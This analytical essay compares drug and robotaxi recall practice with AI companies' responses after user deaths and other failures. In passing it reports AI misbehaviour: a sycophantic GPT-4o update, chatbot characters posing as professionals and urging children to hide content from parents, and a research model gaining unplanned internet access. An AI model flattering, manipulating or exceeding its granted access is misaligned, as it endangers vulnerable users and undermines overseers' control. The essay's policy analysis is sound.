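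Fear of public panic is therefore a weak reason to keep a suspect product in use, at least if the pause is short and the authorities explain it well. The direct harm a pause does to people who need the product is a stronger reason. Pauses have caused some people to miss a vaccine dose during a pandemic, and left multiple sclerosis patients outside the trials without Tysabri for more than a year.

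### Elevidys: a request, a refusal and a partial return

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mostly affects boys and gradually destroys their muscles. Patients receive a single infusion, so a suspension can protect only people who have not yet had it. The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023. A year later it gave full approval for patients aged four and older who could walk, while approval for those who could not walk depended on a further trial.

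By June 2025, two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped US shipments for patients who could not walk. A 51-year-old then died of liver failure after receiving an experimental Sarepta therapy for a different muscular dystrophy. Both therapies used the same type of modified virus to carry a gene into the body.

On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys voluntarily, and Sarepta refused. The company said its data showed no new safety signal in patients who could walk. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025) relays the company's further point that the third patient had received a different product, at a different dose and from a different manufacturing process. In effect, the two sides disagreed about the failure class. The FDA treated the shared virus as a reason to worry about all patients,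 while Sarepta limited the class to patients who could not walk.

Sarepta's distinction between patients who can and cannot walk was plausible, since those who cannot tend to be older and heavier, and the dose generally rises with weight. But the absence of deaths in a small group is weak evidence of safety. If an illustrative 600 patients who could walk had received the drug and none had died, the risk of death could still be as high as 1 in 200.

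Three days after refusing, Sarepta (2025) announced a temporary pause for all US patients, starting at the end of the next day. On July 28, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk. It had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, which had become public in the meantime, was unrelated to the gene therapy. Brazil's regulator thought the likely cause was a viral infection made worse by a suppressed immune system, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *Elevidys shipments for ambulatory DMD patients to resume*.

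The Brazilian case did not explain the reversal, because it was not one of the three deaths that prompted the original request. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* notes that the FDA's announcement did not address those three, and suggests that opposition from patients and their families played a part. Duchenne worsens with time, and a boy who loses the ability to walk during a long pause may lose his chance of treatment. Families' views therefore belong in a benefit-risk decision, although their willingness to accept a risk is not evidence of how large it is.

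In November, the FDA (2025) added a boxed warning about liver failure to Elevidys and removed patients who cannot walk from its approved use. It advised treated patients to stay near a suitable medical facility for at least two months and required the drug's maker, Sarepta, to follow 200 patients for at least a year. Elevidys was still sold in July 2026, though sales were declining, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

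### Why a drug is easier to judge than a chatbot

An FDA case report has fields for the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number, other medicines and the indication, which is the condition the patient was taking the drug for. Some of these have a counterpart for a chatbot, though a general-purpose model has no indication. The model version can stand in for the lot number, and the company's logs record use more precisely than most patients can recall their doses. The company also knows how many people use its product, whereas the FDA often has to estimate how many people take a drug.

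A chatbot has no indication, the specific medical use for which a drug is approved, so it is hard to say which of its benefits should count against a death. For Tysabri, the advisory committee could use figures from controlled trials to compare brain infections with relapses prevented in the same kind of patient. If a chatbot company added up the value of all the emails and spreadsheets its product had helped with, the total could seem to justify almost any number of deaths. With Elevidys, the FDA did not let the benefit to boys who could walk offset liver failure in those who could not.

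The equivalent for a chatbot would be to compare its harms and benefits among people in crisis. The evidence that it helps them is much weaker than the evidence for a drug, because no regulator required a trial before release. Some users credit chatbots with saving their lives, but those accounts are as hard to verify as a claim that a chatbot caused a death.

Restrictions are also easier to enforce for a drug than for a chatbot. A doctor decides who may have Tysabri, and staff at the infusion center check on the patient before each dose. A chatbot user can usually sign up alone, give a false age and not mention a history of depression. The company would have to recognize people at high risk from what they write in order to exclude them.

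The Tysabri that returned to the market in 2006 was the same drug that patients had taken in the trials, so every year of use added to what the FDA knew about it. But when a company retrains a chatbot, some of the evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

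## How car and robotaxi regulators decide on recalls and suspensions

A US carmaker must remedy a safety defect even if the car is otherwise good, but owners may usually keep driving the car until it is repaired. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are subject to the same recall law. In California they also need a state permit, which the state can suspend or restrict immediately. States have stopped robotaxi fleets on far less evidence than the federal government would need to win a recall case in court.

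### The Safety Act test

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires a recall when vehicles have a defect related to safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010), a defect can be in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. The defect is related to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

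NHTSA can decide on its own that a vehicle has a defect. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires the government to notify the maker as soon as it makes an initial decision, based on testing or investigation, that a defect exists. The maker can then dispute the finding and, if NHTSA still orders a recall, challenge the order in court. More often, the maker decides first that there is a defect and then has five working days to report it to NHTSA.

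The five days start when the maker decides that a defect exists, so a company can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. A federal court narrowed this loophole in 1983 by ruling that the duty also applies when a maker should have recognized the defect. Even so, General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could slip, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. It recalled 2.6 million of them in 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and NHTSA fined the company $35 million for reporting late.

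The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires a car's maker to remedy a defect. The ban on selling new cars under an open recall does not cover used ones. Since 2016, rental companies with more than 35 vehicles have not been allowed to rent out cars under an open recall. NHTSA has no general power to stop private owners from driving recalled cars.

In the most dangerous cases, NHTSA and the maker can only urge owners not to drive. In 2016, NHTSA gave this warning to owners of about 313,000 older Hondas and Acuras after laboratory tests found that up to half of their Takata airbag inflators could rupture in a crash. In January 2018, Ford told owners of about 2,900 Ranger pickups to stop driving them after it confirmed a second Ranger death from a ruptured Takata inflator. The trucks in the two deaths had the same build date, which gave Ford a reason to suspect that group.

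A carmaker can fix some software faults with an over-the-air update, but it must still file a recall if the update corrects a safety defect. In 2021, NHTSA questioned Tesla for changing how Autopilot detected emergency vehicles without filing a recall. In February 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because an automated driving feature let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla disabled the feature with an over-the-air update and said it knew of no related crashes.

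### How many failures make a defect

The leading case on the number of failures, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, concerned wheels that broke on Chevrolet and GMC pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. The government obtained 2,361 unverified reports of failures from GM. According to the district court's opinion, GM accepted that the number was significant but said owners had caused the failures by overloading their trucks.

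In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the *Wheels* case, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation. Normal operation includes abuse that the maker could have foreseen, such as some overloading, but the court excluded failures from ordinary age and wear. The court didn't fix what number is significant, which depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safe driving.

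*United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, summarizes the resulting rule. A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and it can be far less than a substantial share of the vehicles. Once the government shows that many failures, the court presumes that the whole class of vehicles has the defect unless the maker proves otherwise.

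Two later D.C. Circuit cases show how much the kind of failure matters. *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned steering arms that broke on old Cadillacs. GM argued that the arms mostly broke at parking speeds, but a driver who loses steering is in obvious danger, and the majority ruled for the government without a trial. The government lost *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), which concerned cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too easily under braking. Unlike a broken steering arm, which has plainly failed, a car that skids may be sound, so the government's evidence was circumstantial.

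A chatbot user's suicide is like the skid because it could have happened without any fault in the product. A saved reply containing dangerous instructions is more like the broken arm. A regulator applying *Wheels* to chatbots would do better to count such replies than deaths.

### Whether one failure could be enough

Read literally, "a significant number of failures" means more than one, so NHTSA would probably struggle to force a recall by pointing to a single event. But there are other ways to prove that vehicles share a fault. If engineers find the same design error in every steering column, the government has direct evidence about all the vehicles. Software makes such evidence easier to get, because engineers can replay the recorded sensor data from a crash. If the same code makes the same mistake again, they have good reason to expect it from every car running that code in those circumstances.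 The courts have not settled whether such evidence, together with one real-world failure, would satisfy the Safety Act.

A manufacturer can act on one failure without waiting for a court. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect report filed with NHTSA, lists a single event. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The company restricted where and when its cars could drive that day. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected system.

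One event can also be enough for NHTSA to open an investigation. It opened one in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and thought there had probably been other such incidents. The agency opened another in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision the same day. Neither investigation stopped the fleet.

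### Uber's fatal test in 2018

States have stopped fleets faster than NHTSA has because they can withdraw permission to operate without first proving a defect. Arizona was the first to do so after a death. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road.

The NTSB, which also investigates some road accidents, found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent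 needless braking. The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

Uber was relying on a human operator to prevent a crash, but she was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX checklist, Uber had left a person to cover a dangerous gap in its software.

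Uber halted its road tests in every city within a day. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days after the crash. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two operators in each car and a lower speed limit. By then it had evidence that the fault was smaller, because its revised software, when run on the data from the crash, detected a pedestrian early enough to brake. The nine-month stop did little harm to the public, since nobody depended on the test cars for transport.

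### Cruise's pedestrian injury in 2023

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, where its operator, GM's Cruise, was running a paid service. A human-driven car hit her first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car at up to 7.7 mph.

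Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its response, found that at least 100 employees already knew about the dragging. In the meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, learned of the dragging from another agency and then obtained the full video.

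On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later.

Because the disclosure was incomplete, it is hard to tell whether the injury alone would have led to a suspension. The DMV let the fleet keep running for three weeks, at first believing that the car had simply stopped after the impact. The dragging was important safety information, so an honest account might have led to a suspension sooner. But if a company is open from the start, a regulator has more reason to trust its explanation and its repair. The DMV also had earlier concerns about Cruise, and in August had asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

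In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The new software would keep a car stationary after a collision of this kind. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's estimate was plausible but optimistic. Its record was one such collision in roughly 5 million miles without a human driver. The Poisson method used earlier for deaths gives a 95% interval from one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. If the true rate had been one in 10 million miles, the high end of Cruise's range, the company would have had about a 39% chance of at least one such collision by then. At the low end, one in 100 million, the chance would have been only 5%. Even at the low end, a fleet driving a billion miles a year would have about 10 such collisions annually, and at the high end about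 100.

The recall did not restore Cruise's permits. Cruise resumed limited driving with human safety drivers in other states in 2024, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has kept its service running through several recalls. Because it owns its whole fleet, it can change every car's software or bar the cars from certain roads without contacting any owners.

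Software updates can be so quick that a recall sometimes follows the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA began investigating in May 2024, and Waymo finished installing new software that December. Waymo decided on a recall only in May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations. The filing came too late to make the cars safer, but it put the fault and the claimed remedy on a public record that NHTSA could later check.

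The school bus fault shows why that record is useful. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. After that, a car could stop for a school bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and decided on a recall on December 2. It counted 12 traffic citations linked to the behavior and no collisions.

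Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. That confidence now looks misplaced. The NTSB is investigating school bus incidents that occurred in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, as it had earlier done with Tesla's Autopilot. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for finishing installation of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*. A suspension during school bus hours would have protected children while Waymo tested its fix, and let the cars run for the rest of the day.

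Five of the recalls began with very different numbers of known events:

| Recall decided or filed | Fault | Vehicles | Known events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software, installed before the recall |
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software, installed before the recall |
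| April 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on routes and weather, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Freeway pause, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Freeway pause, with a final remedy to follow |

The flood recall had the fewest events but one of the fastest responses. Restricting the cars on the day of the event protected people before a permanent fix existed. NHTSA accepted the recall but noted that no remedy had been supplied, and it required Waymo to file an amended report describing one.

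### California's freeway bar

Waymo had already tried once to fix its freeway fault. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when its cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had added countermeasures. Then, on May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

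Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and began installing new software on June 16. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Freeway service began to return on June 25.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo's cars were in eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car drove onto a freeway shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

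The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting November 11. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It acted without waiting for an injury, and it was also responding to new incidents that occurred despite the restrictions and repairs Waymo had made after May.

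KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order's bar stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It kept operating on city streets and testing on freeways with people behind the wheel.

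Days later, Waymo filed two federal recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One covers cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing. The other covers the fault involving the closed lanes. Rivers reported that, as of November 30, the only remedy for it was keeping the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

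### Safer on average, with a known fault

Waymo's record on city streets is much better than that of human drivers. Waymo compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It found 841 fewer crashes that injured someone (an 82% reduction), including 55 fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (a 95% reduction).

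Independent research from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that robotaxis often drive empty, which reduces the number of people who could be injured.

If Waymo's comparison is right, stopping the whole fleet could injure more people than it protects. The company's figures imply that its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.2 serious ones. If a full stop shifted 10 million miles of travel to human drivers, we would expect about 31 more injury crashes, two of them serious. The actual number would depend on how many passengers switched to buses or stayed at home.

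However, these averages don't weaken the case for keeping the cars off freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and the IIHS study covers a period before Waymo ran driverless cars on them. A low crash rate on city streets is poor evidence of how the same software will behave at 65 mph beside a road crew. The lack of collisions in 24 known incursions also doesn't prove that the fault is minor, since the 95% upper limit is still about one collision in every eight incursions. The true limit may be higher, because several of the cars entered the same closure together and their behavior was not independent.

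The construction workers also did not choose the risk they face, and a safer taxi ride for someone else does not compensate them for it. A full comparison would need the rate at which human drivers also enter construction zones on the same roads. But Waymo can remove the risk its own cars pose by keeping them off freeways, and passengers would still benefit from its safer driving in the city. Recall law similarly requires a carmaker to repair faulty brakes even if its airbags are excellent.

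The choice is harder when the fault could appear anywhere the system operates. Cruise, for example, could not have identified in advance the places where its cars might drag someone after a collision. If such a fleet were still safer overall than human drivers, a regulator would have to choose between stopping a service that prevents injuries and letting cars with a known danger keep driving. That choice would depend heavily on how long the repair took. A two-week stop would give up two weeks of the safety benefit and permanently remove the fault if the repair worked, while a two-year stop might lead to more deaths than the fault ever would.

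Chatbot companies face this harder version of the problem, and they have weaker evidence of benefit than Waymo has. A dangerous conversation can begin as a request for homework help, so they can't exclude such conversations in advance the way a robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways.

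## What AI companies did after users were severely harmed

AI companies do not publish anything like Waymo's recall reports, which state when the company learned of a fault and what it changed. Outsiders have to rely on news articles, lawsuits and company announcements to learn how chatbot makers respond to severe harm. Three research groups have used press reports to count what happens after AI systems fail, and their figures suggest that shutdowns are uncommon.

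### How often a failure leads to a stop

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public record of AI failures and controversies. In 47 of them (4%), someone discontinued a product, feature or dataset, either permanently or for a long time. The most common response was a public statement from whoever was responsible, in 541 incidents (51%). Content removals and product recalls followed 11% of the incidents, design changes 11% and compensation 6%.

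The 4% covers incidents ranging from a racially biased photo filter to car crashes, so it doesn't measure how often companies stop a product after a death. It is also uncertain because a language model did most of the coding. The model matched human coders on 87% of the actions in a sample of 200 incidents. Discontinuations are so rare that if the model wrongly reported one in just 1% of the incidents that had none, about 10 of the 47 would be mistakes.

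*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three repositories, including AIAAIC. A language model extracted the reported responses and sorted 6,893 entries into categories. Depending on the repository, 19.5% to 25.2% of these entries included a restriction on the system or its use, and 3.3% to 4.4% included a denial or an attempt to avoid responsibility.

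Restrictions are several times as common in this study as discontinuations are in the earlier one, probably because the category is much wider. It includes pauses in a single country, the removal of individual features and, in one entry, OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would help users reflect on personal problems and remind them to take breaks. The percentages also leave out 2,803 entries for which the model found no response. Counting those as unrestricted would lower the share of restrictions to between 14% and 18%, although some of the articles did not describe an AI incident. The figure for denial is probably too low, since reporters rarely have anything to write about when a company stays silent.

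*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 that involved text-based systems, such as chatbots, and had credible published evidence of the conversation. The operator changed nothing in 69% of these cases, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Only eight systems were shut down, so the 95% interval for that share runs from about 6% to 22%.

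Several of the chatbots that went offline had one narrow job, such as answering customers of the delivery company DPD or of a Chevrolet dealership. A dealership can switch off its chatbot and answer the phone instead, but OpenAI would find it much harder to replace ChatGPT for a billion people. Le Jeune and colleagues also counted harm to the organization running the chatbot, mainly damage to its reputation, so many of their cases hurt nobody physically.

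| Study | Cases | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 incidents of all kinds | Lasting discontinuation of a product, feature or dataset | 4% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 entries with a reported response | Any restriction on the system or its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | 68 documented conversations | Complete shutdown | 12% |

All three studies would miss cases where a company quietly withdrew a faulty version, as well as failures that never reached the press. Most of those unreported failures probably didn't lead the company to stop the system. None of the studies gives separate figures for deaths, so the best evidence about deaths comes from individual cases.

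### Character.AI after the death of Sewell Setzer

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, most of them made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after a conversation with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on October 22, according to Dexerto's *AI company sued over teen's death*. It is unclear whether Character.AI knew of his death before the lawsuit.

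The next day, the company publicly offered its condolences and announced new safety measures for users under 18, as the AI Incident Database records. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a feature that responded to keywords related to suicide. Minors could still talk with the characters for as long as they liked.

More families sued, and in December 2024 Character.AI announced further changes. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, the company planned to remind all users of the time after an hour of chatting and to show a link to a crisis line when a conversation touched on self-harm. It also promised parental controls for early 2025. Gülen (2024) pointed out in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* that parents could not see how their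 children used the app until then.

All of these measures were based on the assumption that the characters would be safe for teenagers if the company controlled what they said and warned users often enough. Character.AI gave up that assumption on October 29, 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Its statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

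The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit until the cutoff. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, dates the cutoff to November 25, which was 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother's lawsuit.

Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for minors over four weeks so that teenagers would have time to adjust. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that some might harm themselves when they lost access, and asked the state to warn the public. Her concern is a good argument for a gradual cutoff, but a much weaker one for the year of open-ended chat that preceded it. The cutoff also depends on knowing which users are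 minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about the planned age checks, though child safety advocates praised the decision.

Garcia and the company have since settled. The company, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says that the platform will keep running while it looks for a buyer. If no suitable bid arrives, the company will wind the platform down.

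Character.AI could therefore shut down completely for lack of a buyer, without anyone deciding that it was too dangerous to run. A sale also carries risks, because a new owner would take over the safety problems and possibly the records of users' private chats. In October, 40 state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists their concerns, including characters that posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. On November 4, the court approved bidding rules, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

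### OpenAI after the death of Adam Raine

OpenAI knew of Adam Raine's death by August 26, 2025, when his parents sued. The company disputes that ChatGPT caused his death, but on the day of the lawsuit it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT running, including for long conversations, while it worked on the problem. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, the company promised after the death to make emergency services easier to reach, add ways to connect users with people they trust, and strengthen protections for teenagers. In September it began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to work out a reply. On September 29 it released parental controls that could alert a parent if a teenager showed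 signs of acute distress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. He took a different view of adults, writing in mid-October that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and would relax the restrictions in most cases.

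Altman was weighing benefits against risks, as medicines regulators do. But he announced his conclusion seven weeks after the lawsuit and about two weeks before OpenAI published test results that outsiders could examine. The benefits and risks also fell on different people, since users without mental health problems would gain a more enjoyable product while users in crisis would face most of any remaining danger.

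OpenAI and Character.AI both relied heavily on detecting dangerous conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues tested such detection by running their 68 harmful conversations, and corrected versions of them, through ten moderation systems. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only eight of the harmful conversations. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged 61 when given each whole conversation and a list of hazards, with five false alarms. The test was hard on ordinary filters because many of the conversations contained false information, which those filters are not built to catch. Still, a filter that reads one message at a time can easily miss a danger that develops over many messages.

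Better detection might not have helped Adam Raine, because OpenAI's systems had already flagged 377 of his messages. His parents allege that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. If they are right, OpenAI mainly lacked a rule for how to respond to repeated flags. It could have kept the model available and added such a rule, for example to pause the conversation until a person had reviewed it.

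### OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for messages about violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan and banned the account instead.

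OpenAI had banned the attacker eight months before the shooting. The attacker got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

OpenAI then contacted the police, made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and promised to get better at catching banned users who return. It said it would have reported the original account under the new criteria. Altman apologized to the town in April. The company kept the model in service throughout.

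Withdrawing the model would have been a poor remedy for this failure. OpenAI's software had flagged the danger, but the company's staff judged the warning too weak to pass on. The same staff would have applied the same rule with a replacement model. However, plaintiffs suing over the shooting also blame ChatGPT's replies. If replaying the conversations showed that the model tended to encourage violent plans, the case for restricting it would be much stronger.

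Reporting more users can also do harm. Many people write about violence they will never commit, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone in distress. OpenAI had given similar concerns as a reason for its original threshold. That threshold missed the attacker in this shooting, but one case is not enough to estimate how many harmless people would be reported to the police under a lower one.

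### Stops made for other reasons

AI companies have stopped or restricted products much faster when the problem did not involve a user's death. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. About six months later, it restored the feature for some paying users.

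In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after finishing its release. The earlier version it restored was probably the one in service when Adam Raine died about two weeks before. There is no sign that OpenAI knew of his death at the time, but in fixing the sycophancy, the rollback may have brought back a version with a different fault.

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that one of them had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying models, within about two days. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and never meant consumers to use it for factual questions. Developers could still use the same models through the API.

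In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok after users had it make sexualized images of real people, including children. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make the same kinds of images. Less than a week later, it said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The large pauses of late 2026 involved models not yet released to the public. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether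 a model behaves as its developer intends.

In November 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. He said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

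| Case | What went wrong | When the company knew | What it changed | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Setzer | User's death, February 2024 | By October 22, 2024 | Warnings and content limits, then an age limit | Open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 |
| OpenAI, Raine | User's death, April 2025 | By August 26, 2025 | Routing of sensitive chats, parental controls | Nothing |
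| OpenAI, Tumbler Ridge | Eight killings by a user, February 2026 | Account flagged in June 2025 | Rules for reporting users to police | One account, before the shooting |
| Google, Gemini | Inaccurate images of people | February 2024 | New image model | Images of people, for about six months |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Sycophantic replies | By April 27, 2025 | Return to an earlier version | The faulty update |
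| Google, Gemma | False allegation about a senator | By late October 2025 | Access limited to developers | Use through AI Studio |
| xAI, Grok | Sexualized images of real people | By early January 2026 | Limits on making and editing images | Some kinds of image editing |
| OpenAI, research model | Unplanned internet access | By September 20, 2026 | No live internet access during frontier training | Training and evaluation, for 11 days |
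| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | By September 28, 2026 | Released a later model instead | The planned release |
| Anthropic, new frontier models | Misuse filters not yet good enough | Not tied to an incident | Work on the filters | General release, from November 2026 |

### Why the deaths led to fewer stops

Companies could see what had gone wrong with Gemini and Grok by looking at the images, without having to establish what a user would have done without the system. The public could see the images too, so every day of delay brought more bad publicity. A harmful private conversation, by contrast, may stay hidden until a family sues.

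The quick stops were also narrow. Google could switch off images of people and leave the rest of Gemini working, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. Companies have no comparable way to stop dangerous replies to people in crisis. Character.AI found a partial substitute by excluding minors, which protected teenagers whose age it identified correctly but not vulnerable adults.

California's rules of evidence may also discourage companies from withdrawing a model after a user's death. Plaintiffs there cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court ruled in 1974 that they can use them in strict liability claims, which the Raines are also making. Plaintiffs might therefore use a withdrawal as evidence that the model was defective. This is probably a minor factor, since OpenAI made many other changes after the Raine lawsuit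 despite the same risk.

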